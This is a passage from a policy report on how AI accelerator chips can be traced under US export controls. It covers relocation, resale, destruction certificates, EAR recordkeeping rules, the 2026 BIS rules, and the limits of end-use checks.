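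Missing repairs may be a clue that chips have been diverted. Nvidia normally gives a three-year warranty and, outside China, usually replaces a defective GPU that is still covered, according to Reuters' sources. A lawful fleet of 50,000 chips, the number Nvidia could not find in its first audit of Megaspeed, should produce about 1,650 GPU faults a year at the middle rate. If a buyer that size never returned any, Nvidia would have reason to ask where the chips were. The signal is weak because customers may deal with the server maker instead of Nvidia, so the comparison would also need the server maker's return files.

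### When a move needs permission

How the EAR treats a move depends on which border the chip crosses, if any, and whether its user or use changes, regardless of distance. Every row of the table except the last covers chips that have already left the United States.

| What happens | EAR term | Documents that normally arise |
|---|---|---|
| The server moves to another cabinet or hall; same user and use | None | Work order, edited asset record |
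| The server stays put; the end user or end use changes | In-country transfer | Contract, billing record |
| It moves to another site in the country; same user and use | None, unless a license ties it to an address | Work order, packing list, waybill |
| It moves to another foreign country, whoever owns it | Reexport | Packing list, waybill, customs declarations, license or exception |
| It leaves the United States | Export | The same, plus a US export filing |

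An in-country transfer or a reexport does not always need a license, but the company has to settle the question before the truck leaves.

The third row matters most for anyone trying to find chips. A cloud company could move 5,000 GPUs from one Malaysian city to another without US government approval if it kept the same customers and its license named no address. An official who then visited the original address would find an empty hall, but the company would have broken no rule. The move would be recorded in the company's own work orders and the haulier's waybills, which usually count crates rather than individual chips.

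Proposals for closer tracking differ on whether companies must report a move that doesn't change ownership. CNAS would have companies notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership, which would not cover the Malaysian move because the owner is the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers of high-end chips apply for licenses that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. This proposal would cover the Malaysian move but require many more notices. It would also have to define relocation so that companies didn't need to report every server moved between cabinets.

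A move across a border creates better evidence, because customs officers in both countries receive declarations. The owner must declare a value even though it is only moving its own property. But the international customs codes have no separate category for AI servers, and a declaration need not list GPU serial numbers, so the paperwork shows that servers crossed the border but not which ones.

An operator that sends a failed GPU from one foreign country to a repair depot in another is reexporting it and needs a legal basis for that shipment. License Exception RPL expressly covers the return trip after servicing.

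Moving equipment can also separate GPUs from the rack they are recorded under. If the owner ships an NVL72 rack with its trays packed separately, the rack's serial number stays with the cabinet while its 72 GPUs travel in other boxes. Staff may then put trays back in different racks, which leaves many GPUs linked to the wrong rack in the record even though every chip arrived.

### Selling used chips

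Few of the newer accelerators have reached the second-hand market through retirement, because owners keep them running. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google has said that its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully used. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that chips last, but a long life is plausible, and it means that large-scale disposal is still to come.

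Older chips already change hands cheaply. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a large language model on used V100 GPUs that cost about $60 each. Its builders sorted and stress-tested the chips, and had to rely on their own skills for repairs because the chips came without vendor support. Without that support, the maker has no particular reason to learn who owns the chips now.

The V100, from 2017, is well below the 4,800-point threshold for the strictest export controls. The A100 is just above it, at 4,992 points, and because the controls have no age limit, a six-year-old A100 needs the same care as a new one.

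When machines are sold, both parties keep an invoice, the seller records a disposal in its books and the buyer creates a new asset record. If the seller had borrowed against the machines, the lender also has to release its claim. Neither party has to send these documents to the maker, and a sale between two companies inside the United States usually needs no export license, so the government may not learn of it either. Each broker involved adds another sale to the trail and knows whom it bought from and whom it sold to, but the machines can be resold several times on an invoice for "32 servers, tested" that lists no GPU serial numbers.

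The link between a server's serial number and its GPUs is most likely to break when a dealer takes the server apart. An eight-GPU server may be worth more in pieces, so the dealer removes the GPU modules and sells the case, processors and memory to another buyer. The buyer of the case then registers a server with the original serial number. An investigator searching for that number would find it in a legitimate company's database and might conclude that the eight GPUs were there too. The seller can prevent this by listing each GPU under its server before the sale, as Sims Lifecycle asks its customers to do for their equipment.

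### Proof of erasure and proof of destruction

At the end of a machine's life, the owner usually hires a recycling company, which may resell working parts, recover metals and shred the rest. The recycler then issues a certificate of destruction. A good certificate lists each item's serial number and the method, date and place, but some give only a number of pallets or a weight.

A destruction certificate that lists serial numbers is evidence about those GPUs if the recycler scanned each one as it went into the shredder. If the recycler copied the numbers from the customer's list, the certificate only repeats the customer's claim. The recycler also works for the owner, and normally nobody else watches the shredding.

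Companies care about these certificates mainly because of data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in September 2025, describes three levels of sanitizing, or making the data on a device infeasible to recover. "Clear" uses ordinary commands to overwrite or reset the storage. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory. "Destroy" also leaves the device unable to store anything. Owners often choose "clear" or "purge" so that they can sell the equipment.

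A GPU is especially easy to erase without destroying it. Its main memory is dynamic memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. For this type of memory, the 2014 edition of the guidelines called for disconnecting the power and removing any battery. An owner could follow that advice by unplugging the GPU, and the chip could be sold the same day. The board also has a small amount of permanent storage for firmware, which needs separate treatment, but that does not harm the processor either.

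A sanitization certificate for an AI server may also cover only its drives. A recycler could shred the drives, truthfully certify the server as sanitized, and sell all eight GPUs. Anyone who used the certificate to remove those GPUs from an export-control record would be counting working chips as destroyed.

A disposal record has to show that the processor itself was destroyed. Cutting off the connector or crushing one corner of the board may be enough for accounting purposes, but a workshop might still move the processor to another board. The record would need the GPU's own serial number, read immediately before shredding, and a witness with no financial stake in the chip's resale.

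### Verified decommissioning

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose "verified decommissioning" for any AI chip that its owner writes off as broken or outdated, modeled on how states dispose of chemical and nuclear materials. This is meant to stop supposedly dead chips from being quietly resold. They give no procedure, and elsewhere in their paper they list verifying the decommissioning of obsolete chips among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

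The number of failed GPUs to destroy looks manageable at a large site. A fleet of 100,000 with 3,300 failures a year would produce about 275 failed GPUs a month, and one inspector could probably watch them all being shredded in a day. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest tamper-evident cameras in data centers to confirm that declared chips remain on site, and an operator could point one at the shredder. Small owners are harder to monitor, since a university with 128 GPUs may scrap only one a year.

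Identifying the chip is a bigger problem. An obsolete chip that still runs can report its serial number and, if the model supports attestation, prove its identity just before it is shredded. A chip too damaged to start can do neither, so the inspector must rely on its label. A dishonest owner could put labels from working H100s on dead boards bought for scrap, have an official watch the destruction, and sell the H100s. Few owners have retired their newer chips yet, so failed chips, which the scheme identifies least reliably, probably make up most of what it would handle.

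Returning the unit to its maker solves part of this problem, because the maker can open it and compare the processor with its own production records. Return also suits the companies better than destruction, since makers want to learn why units failed and can repair some of them. A rule that forced operators to shred everything would waste repairable hardware. The RPL exception already accepts either return or destruction. BIS could start by adding AI chips to the goods for which RPL exporters must keep a certification. That would produce a document for each failed chip replaced abroad under the exception, though an exporter's certification is much weaker evidence than a witnessed destruction.

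Neither version would cover an owner who never declares the chip dead and sells it as a working GPU, because only a rule about sales would apply. How much smuggling goes through the scrap route is also unknown. The largest publicly alleged cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, concern new servers bought in bulk, so strict control of disposal would have done little to prevent them. The argument for such control becomes stronger as the chips sold since 2022 age and their owners start to replace them by the hundred thousand.

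## What records do the Export Administration Regulations require?

Part 762 of the EAR is the main law that requires companies to keep records of controlled AI chips, such as repair tickets, packing lists and invoices. It applies to everything the EAR control. It mostly requires companies to keep records they already have and rarely requires them to create new ones. BIS's online copy, *Part 762*, gives the wording in force on June 7, 2026.

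### Who has to keep records

Section 762.1 covers exports from the United States and any known reexport, in-country transfer or diversion of the exported item. It also covers any other transaction subject to the EAR, which can include sales of servers made abroad.

The requirement also covers records of negotiations. A seller need not keep a simple inquiry that it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the deal likely to break the rules. A distributor that refuses a suspicious order for 500 servers should therefore keep the emails, which may matter later because the buyer can try another distributor.

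An American server maker that sells abroad and its freight forwarder must both keep records, because the section applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction as a principal or an agent. It also applies to anyone, in any country, whom another provision of the EAR requires to keep records. For a data center operator in Malaysia, any duty to keep records usually comes from this second rule.

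### What they have to keep

Section 762.2 lists contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, books of account, financial records and export control documents such as licenses. It ends with a catch-all for any other records of a covered transaction that a company has "made or obtained".

Suppose a server maker exports 50 eight-GPU servers on an invoice that lists 50 server serial numbers. Under that wording, it complies by keeping the invoice, even if nobody recorded the 400 GPU serial numbers. If the factory did save a file of the GPU numbers for that shipment, the catch-all probably requires the company to keep that file too. A maker that records more about its exports therefore has more records to keep and hand over.

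Firearms are the exception, because section 762.2(a)(11) requires parties to keep the serial number, make, model and caliber of certain exported guns. No equivalent provision covers AI chips. Section 762.3 also lets companies discard warranty certificates for most products, but not those for certain firearms if the certificate has an address outside the United States. A GPU maker can therefore discard a certificate that shows who registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur. If it later sends that customer a replacement chip, it has to keep records of the shipment, which is itself an export or a reexport.

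Part 762 also has a model for a much fuller record, in a provision BIS wrote on Libya that few companies still need. It applies only to goods that needed a license for Libya in April 2004 and that go there under a specific license from the US Treasury. The licensee must record when and how each item traveled, its value, its export classification and where in Libya people will use it. The record must also show who else may get temporary access to the item, and when it is used up, destroyed or sent out of the country. For an AI server, the same list would cover the data center's address, the tenants and the date of disposal.

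BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that took effect on November 19, amended Part 762 along with nine other parts of the EAR. Some of the changes to Part 762 probably just update outdated references, because it refers to several license exceptions that BIS created in January 2025, and the rule abolished a number of them. BIS does not mention serial numbers in its summary of the rule.

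### Originals, copies and searches

Under section 762.4, a company must keep each record in the form in which it received or created it. Section 762.5 allows copies instead, but they must be legible and the company must be able to print them. The copying system must also preserve the first version, record who made each later change and when, and prevent anyone from altering this stored information.

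When a server gets a new tenant, staff often type the new name over the old one in the asset database. That was harmless while a change of tenant had no legal effect, but since November 2026 the old entry may be evidence of when a machine's use changed. It is debatable whether a live database entry counts as an original record of a transaction. An operator that exports a dated copy every month would avoid this question.

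A company that stores scanned documents must be able to find all the records of a transaction by the name of a party, by country or by a reference number on the original, but need not be able to find them by serial number. Suppose customs officers in Hong Kong find a smuggled server and BIS asks the maker who bought it. If BIS can name the customer, the maker has to produce the invoice. If BIS has only the serial number, the maker can answer quickly only if it keeps a searchable list of serial numbers, as large makers generally do for warranties.

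### Five years from the last known event

Section 762.6 sets the period at five years from the latest of several events:

- the export of the item from the United States
- any known reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of it
- any other end of the transaction, in writing or otherwise

Suppose an American seller exports a server to a cloud company in Malaysia on March 10, 2025. On June 1, 2028, the cloud company sells it to another Malaysian company, which will use it for its own work. This sale is an in-country transfer.

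If the American seller never learns of the resale, it may discard its records on March 10, 2030. If it learns of it, perhaps because the new owner asks for a repair, it must keep them until June 1, 2033. A three-year support contract could also extend the period, since the seller might count the end of support in March 2028 as the end of the transaction and keep its records until March 2033.

A seller that doesn't track what happens to its servers therefore has to keep records for less time than one that keeps in touch with its customers. The shorter period may also end while a server is still in use, as Amazon's A100 servers show. The only document linking a server from 2025 to its first buyer may be gone by the time anyone asks about it.

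The wording fits foreign-made servers badly. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is never exported from the United States, so the first event on the list never happens. The period would presumably run from the end of the sale, or from a later transfer that the seller knows about.

Once BIS or another government agency asks for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission. This applies even if the five-year retention period has already ended.

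### Handing records over

Section 762.7 lets BIS officials inspect and copy records at no charge. In the United States, officials first ask the company to cooperate. If it refuses, they can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it.

A company abroad that must keep records must also produce them when BIS asks, but the section provides no subpoena for that case. BIS relies mostly on its control over future supplies. In the November rule, it threatens foreign parties involved in evasion with temporary export prohibitions and placement on the Entity List. These threats give an operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips a strong reason to answer, but hardly any to a shell company that has already sold its servers.

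Requests for documents are separate from visits to the site, which have their own procedure and limits.

### What an export filing contains

The US government's record of an export is the Electronic Export Information, a form that the exporter or its agent submits through a government system before the goods leave. The form is required for any shipment that needs an export license. Other shipments generally need one if the goods under a single customs code are worth more than $2,500, and any AI server is worth more than that.

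The form identifies the American seller, the foreign consignee and the destination country, and gives the goods' customs code, description, quantity, value, weight and port. For controlled goods it also gives the export classification and a code for the legal basis of the shipment. In 2025, for example, the Census Bureau bulletin *New BIS License Type C75* instructed filers to enter C75 when they used an exception for small quantities of chips. That exception allowed each end user 26.9 million points of total processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to notify BIS when it reached the limit, presumably because no single seller could know what other sellers had shipped.

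The form has no general field for serial numbers, although exporters of used cars have to enter each vehicle's identification number. It also doesn't show the tenant, the headquarters of the buyer's parent company or the hall where the servers will go. The consignee's address may be an office or a warehouse. The form covers only goods that leave the United States, so it omits servers that go directly from Asian factories to Asian data centers.

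A foreign operator cannot use the form to check its own records either. The Census Bureau's rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, prohibits the American exporter and its agent from disclosing the filing to any foreign person or government, even a foreign company that is a party to the sale. The operator can still use the invoice and the packing list, which are more likely to contain serial numbers. A Malaysian customs officer who wanted to compare American filings with Malaysian import declarations would have to ask the US government.

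The same rule, 15 CFR 30.10, requires all parties to an export, including the carrier and the foreign buyer if it is a principal party to the export, to keep their documents for five years from the date of export. During that time, the Census Bureau, customs officers or BIS can require them to produce invoices, orders, packing lists and correspondence. The Census Bureau keeps its own copy of each filing, but the companies must still keep their records. If another agency sets a longer period, the longer one applies.

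### Ten years for sanctions records

BIS still requires companies to keep records for five years, but the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces US sanctions, requires ten. Congress extended the time limit for bringing sanctions cases from five years to ten in April 2024, and the Treasury lengthened its record-keeping period to match in March 2025. The Treasury's rule also requires a full and accurate record of each transaction, so a company that never made any records could be in breach.

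Most AI chip sales involve no sanctioned party or country, so the ten-year rule doesn't reach them. If one did, the server in the example above would have these dates:

| Who keeps the records | Rule | May discard them from |
|---|---|---|
| American seller that never learns of the resale | EAR | March 10, 2030 |
| American seller that learns of the resale | EAR | June 1, 2033 |
| Seller, agent and carrier | Census Bureau | March 10, 2030 |
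| Seller, if the export falls under sanctions rules | Treasury | March 10, 2035 |

Because smugglers use shell companies, an exporter may learn years after a sale that the real buyer was under sanctions. A cautious exporter would therefore keep all its chip records for ten years. An invoice with a list of serial numbers takes up little space, so storage costs almost nothing, but the company would have more records to produce if BIS asked for them.

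### January 2026: conditions for selling H200s to China

Three BIS measures in 2026 changed what companies have to know about their buyers. The first, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), attached conditions to the case-by-case licenses for H200-class chips.

The conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s for use in American data centers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Checking this requires the two shipment totals but no serial numbers.

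An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips perform as the license application describes. This is meant to stop a seller from shipping stronger chips under a license for weaker ones. The review could also produce an independent list of the chips in each shipment, since a technician testing a GPU can read its serial number with the same software. But the condition concerns the chips' capabilities, so a laboratory could meet it without passing on such a list. The laboratory might also test only a sample, because the condition requires a review of each shipment, not each chip.

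Finally, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must include a list of remote users. The screening records would normally stay in China. BIS can ask for them, but Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. BIS would probably learn more from the list in the application than from later requests.

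### May 2026: buyers with Chinese parents

Since November 2023, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and the other countries in Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS moved the requirement from one section of the EAR to another in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan, so companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

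A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to industry confusion. In the meantime, some sellers may have supplied Chinese subsidiaries in Southeast Asia, believing they needed no license.

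This left data centers with a problem, because the EAR generally forbid anyone to store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that, under the guidance, genuine data center operators whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips.

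The assurance is useful but less secure than a license. BIS can withdraw guidance more easily than it can change a regulation, and an operator would have to show that it was genuine and otherwise compliant. The best evidence would be the purchase order, the arrival date, the customer's contract and any statement the customer made about its parent company when signing. An operator that bought its servers from a distributor may have no clear legal duty to keep any of these.

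Sellers also have to establish where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore address, for example, is not enough, because a chain of holding companies can run through several countries. Ownership can also change after the sale, so a seller needs to record the date it checked.

### November 2026: licenses for five more countries

The public may comment on the interim final rule until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In it, BIS calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, under an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

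The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also applies to transfers inside those countries, so a distributor in Singapore needs a license to resell servers to another Singaporean company. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The exclusion for buyers with US headquarters depends on "certain reporting requirements", which BIS does not specify in its summary. Morrison Foerster explains that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must do the reporting, not the buyer. An American cloud company that moved its own servers from Singapore to Malaysia would be the reexporter and would have to report the move.

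BIS should now receive either a license application or a report for most new chips that lawfully enter the five countries. Before November it received neither for most sales to Malaysia, which needed no license unless the buyer or its parent came from a restricted country. Whether officials could use the reports to trace chips depends on what information the reports include. With a company name, a model and a quantity, BIS could add up how many H200-class chips American companies had in Malaysia and ask those companies for their own totals to compare. It would need serial numbers to tell whether a server found in Shenzhen contained any of those chips, and installation addresses to know where to look for the rest.

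### A license for a chip that has not moved

Until November, renting out computing power was largely outside the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy 10,000 H100s could lawfully rent them in Malaysia.

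The new section 744.24 ended that for rentals above the 12-million-point threshold, unless the data center has a license. The rule also covers computing provided indirectly, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a middleman it knows will rent to a Chinese company.

The same requirement can arise later. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 200 eight-GPU H100 servers to European companies. In 2027 some of those customers leave, and the operator rents 100 of the servers to a Chinese company. Those servers' 800 GPUs total about 12.7 million points, which is over the threshold. The change of use is a transfer, so the operator needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original export.

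Splitting the servers between buildings may not keep an operator under the threshold, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one unit. An operator that rented 50 such servers to Chinese companies at one site and 60 at another would be under the threshold at each, with about 6.3 million and 7.6 million points. If the sites were linked, the operator would have 13.9 million points and need a license.

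A company also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content. The chip counts even if the rest of the server is foreign. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 1,000 H100s for its shopping recommendations without triggering the requirement, but not to train a large language model. The chips, customer and invoice might be the same in both cases, so only a record of the stated use would distinguish them. That record depends on the customer's word unless the operator can see what the chips are running.

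To follow section 744.24, an operator needs to know how much computing power each customer had on each date, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and which sites share workloads. Billing systems hold some of this information. Computing power on shared machines is harder to count, for example if a Chinese customer has a GPU for only six hours a day. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies send BIS comments on the aggregation method, among other points.

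Data centers that provided this much computing to such customers before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. An operator that rented to Chinese customers in 2024 or 2025 should therefore keep its records of those customers, even if the contracts have ended.

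### What is left of the validated end-user program

A validated end user is a buyer that the US government approves in advance, so sellers can ship to it without a separate license each time. BIS extended this program to data centers in 2024. In the rule, BIS described the change as a way to allow AI chips into "highly trusted environments" in countries where a license was otherwise required. Under the original terms, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* summarizes, several US agencies had to approve the applicant, and the applicant's host government had to give assurances. The data center had to accept on-site reviews, meet physical security and cybersecurity standards, and report to BIS. BIS would then list it by name and location.

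This was the most complete arrangement in the EAR for tracing chips. It tied the permission to a known site and gave BIS reports and a right to visit.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data center category into universal and national validated end users, with limits on total processing performance for the national ones. *New BIS License Types C76*, a Census Bureau bulletin on the export filing codes, notes that a national validated end user could list a corporate address instead of the data center's physical address. In that case, an exporter could confirm that the buyer had approval, but the public list would not show where the chips were supposed to be.

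BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded the regulations implementing it in November 2026. The universal and national categories came from that rule, so they were probably removed too. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention validated end users, but the rule amends Part 748, which contains the program's terms. Whether the 2024 category returns in its original form therefore depends on the new wording of section 748.15. In the five newly restricted countries, an operator without a US parent should assume for now that its suppliers need ordinary licenses.

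### What a foreign operator has to keep

A Malaysian company that bought 200 H100 servers from a local distributor in 2024 would probably have no clear duty under Part 762 to keep an inventory if it was not a party to their export, had no US parent and used the servers only for its own work. It could replace GPUs without recording their serial numbers, move servers between halls without a log, and discard the purchase invoice when Malaysian tax law allows. BIS could argue that the purchase was itself a transaction subject to the EAR, but it would still have to show that the company was under US jurisdiction or that another provision required it to keep records.

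The duty is clearer when the operator takes on a role in the export rules. An operator that signed an end-use statement for a seller's license application should keep the statement, because section 762.2 refers to the provision on these statements. It should also keep any records required by license conditions that the seller passed on. If the operator later sells 50 servers to a company in Thailand, it becomes a reexporter and needs a license or must file a report. It should keep the contract, correspondence and shipping documents for at least five years.

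The November rule gives many more foreign operators such a role. BIS expects data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. An operator that exceeds the threshold has to apply for a license and keep the papers. The recordkeeping duties of an operator that stays under it are less certain. If the Malaysian company rents 90 of its servers to Chinese customers, it provides about 11.4 million points and needs no license under section 744.24. It may also have no express duty to keep the billing records that would prove it stayed under the threshold.

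## How does a US end-use check work, and how much can it cover?

A foreign operator may have no duty to keep records showing where its chips are, so BIS also sends officials to check in person. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign company to confirm that it is a genuine buyer, or that the goods it received are where they should be and are being used as permitted. Checks cover everything under the EAR, so officials must divide their time between AI servers and other items such as aircraft parts, laboratory equipment and firearms.

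### Before the sale or after delivery

A pre-license check happens while BIS considers a license application. An official tries to confirm that the buyer exists, does the business it claims to do and could plausibly use the goods. For an order of AI servers, that could mean seeing the data center, or at least a contract for enough floor space and power. The seller still has the chips at this stage, so the visit can only test the buyer's claims.

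In a post-shipment verification, the official asks to see the goods after delivery. BIS can choose to verify any shipment under the EAR, whether or not it needed a license.

Almost all end-use checks are post-shipment verifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,786 of them and 54 pre-license checks in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The 1,840 checks took place in 73 countries. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check for every 565 applications.

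The November rule requires licenses for five more countries, so BIS can now make pre-license checks on many buyers there whose purchases previously needed no license.

### How BIS picks a shipment

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The auditors examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, but BIS uses the same process elsewhere.

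Export compliance specialists at BIS start by searching shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. They do much of this by hand in spreadsheets, going through millions of lines a year. BIS issues a document that sets priorities for the search, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One specialist looked for shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.

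Older shipments of AI chips are harder to check, because an official who arrives in the fourth year after shipment may have to trace several legitimate moves before a missing chip suggests a problem.

The search also misses servers shipped directly from Asian factories to Asian data centers, because those shipments create no US export filing. BIS has to learn of them from intelligence, a license application or the seller.

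### Who goes, and what they look at

Once a supervisor approves a check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The official who will make the visit then works with the US embassy and the host government to schedule it.

Export control officers, who are BIS employees posted at embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. Under its Sentinel Program, BIS sends special agents from the United States to countries the officers don't cover. Commerce Department trade staff at embassies also make some checks, although their main work is promoting American exports. In a 2025 report on firearms, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that BIS had no reasonable assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial, because it had given them no guidance on either point.

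Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the shipping documents. The inspector general lists the usual ones: the license and its conditions, the export filing, the airway bill or bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and a description or picture of the product. Serial numbers are not on that list, so the officer will have them only if the invoice includes them or somebody asks the maker.

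Specialists are not required to obtain any of these documents. For 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, the case system held no shipping records or evidence from the visit. For seven, the specialists could not find any papers at all, not even the officer's trip report.

### With a list of serial numbers, or only a quantity

Suppose a seller shipped 50 eight-GPU servers to a company in Johor, and an officer visits a year later.

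If the papers list only "50 servers", the officer can count 50 machines of the right model and see that they are running. That would expose a shell company with an empty office, but any 50 servers of that model would pass. A company that bought 50 from each of two distributors could send the first batch to China and still get favorable results when both purchases were checked, by showing the second batch each time.

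With the serial numbers of the 50 servers, the officer can tell which purchase the machines came from, so the company cannot show the same batch for two purchases without forging labels. If only 47 numbers match, the company has to explain what happened to three specific servers, and a sale, move or repair should have left a document.

To confirm that the GPUs are inside, the officer also needs the 400 GPU serial numbers and a way to read them from the running machines. Even an honest company would fail to match all of them, because technicians would replace around 13 of the 400 in a year at the middle rate estimated earlier, about 3.3%. The officer would therefore need the repair tickets too. Smugglers can also copy serial numbers, and some buyers have reportedly duplicated those of servers, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*.

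The November rule made the machines' users relevant, and the officer would have to examine contracts and bills as well as hardware to check who they are. The findings apply only to the day of the visit, since the company could move everything afterward.

BIS could improve these visits cheaply by requiring specialists to get the maker's serial-number file before any check on AI servers.

### Three ratings and what follows

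The officer recommends a rating, the specialist enters it in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The inspector general reported how often BIS took the steps its guidance calls for in the Russia and Belarus checks of fiscal 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | Expected follow-up | Result in 676 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item as the rules and any license allow | None | 544 checks |
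| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the company to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 checks; 7 had no lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the company to the watch list; consider the Unverified List | 94 checks; 15 companies never reached the watch list |

The watch list flags a company for closer screening when the company is involved in a license application, so a smuggler who sets up a new company for each purchase would mostly escape the list.

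The public Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm through a check. An unverified rating does not prove wrongdoing, since the company may have moved or the host government may have blocked the visit. Once a company is listed, sellers can no longer use license exceptions, including the RPL exception for replacement parts, to supply it. Before supplying it with items that need no license, sellers must get a signed statement in which the company agrees, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks.

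In the cases the inspector general studied, only eight of the 94 unverified checks led BIS to list a company, and specialists said they should have nominated the companies in 19 others. One of those companies had not replied to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

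The Entity List is harsher. Supplying a listed company with any item its entry covers, often everything under the EAR, requires a license, which BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from several departments decides which companies to list. An unfavorable check can lead to a listing if the evidence shows a threat to US security or foreign policy.

A company can also face listing because its government blocks a check. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process for the Entity List. A company could easily empty a hall of servers in those four months, so the policy mainly puts pressure on governments whose companies want to keep buying.

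### Officers and money

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted in 10 locations abroad, according to its reply to the inspector general. Two special agents traveled for the Sentinel Program. Over those two years, BIS conducted 2,988 end-use checks, or about 1,500 a year.

If the same 11 officers made all the 2025 checks, each averaged about 147, or roughly three a week, while covering several countries. That leaves little time to read 400 GPU serial numbers and trace the exceptions. The workload may be lighter, because Congress has since provided money for more officers and BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026, though it doesn't say how many work abroad.

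BIS's public accounts don't give a separate cost for end-use checks, but its wider budget is growing quickly:

- GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, an increase of $97 million, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.
- For fiscal 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put defense-related activities at $239 million, about double the 2024 level. This category includes license reviews as well as enforcement.
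- For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $450 million for the whole bureau, as Bruna Avellar of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). That is about a tenth of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia chips.

Hiring and training officers takes time, even with more funding. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS had staff turnover of nearly 20% and processed about 25% fewer licenses.

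### Checks against servers shipped

The only official ratio of checks to exports covers all products. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications and 9.35 million exports for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one check for every 14,600 exports.

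BIS objected to this kind of comparison when the inspector general made it in the May audit. Most American exports, such as soybeans, fall outside its authority or carry little risk. The objection is fair, and a better comparison would use controlled AI servers. But BIS doesn't publish how many of its checks concern AI chips, and nobody publishes how many controlled servers go abroad.

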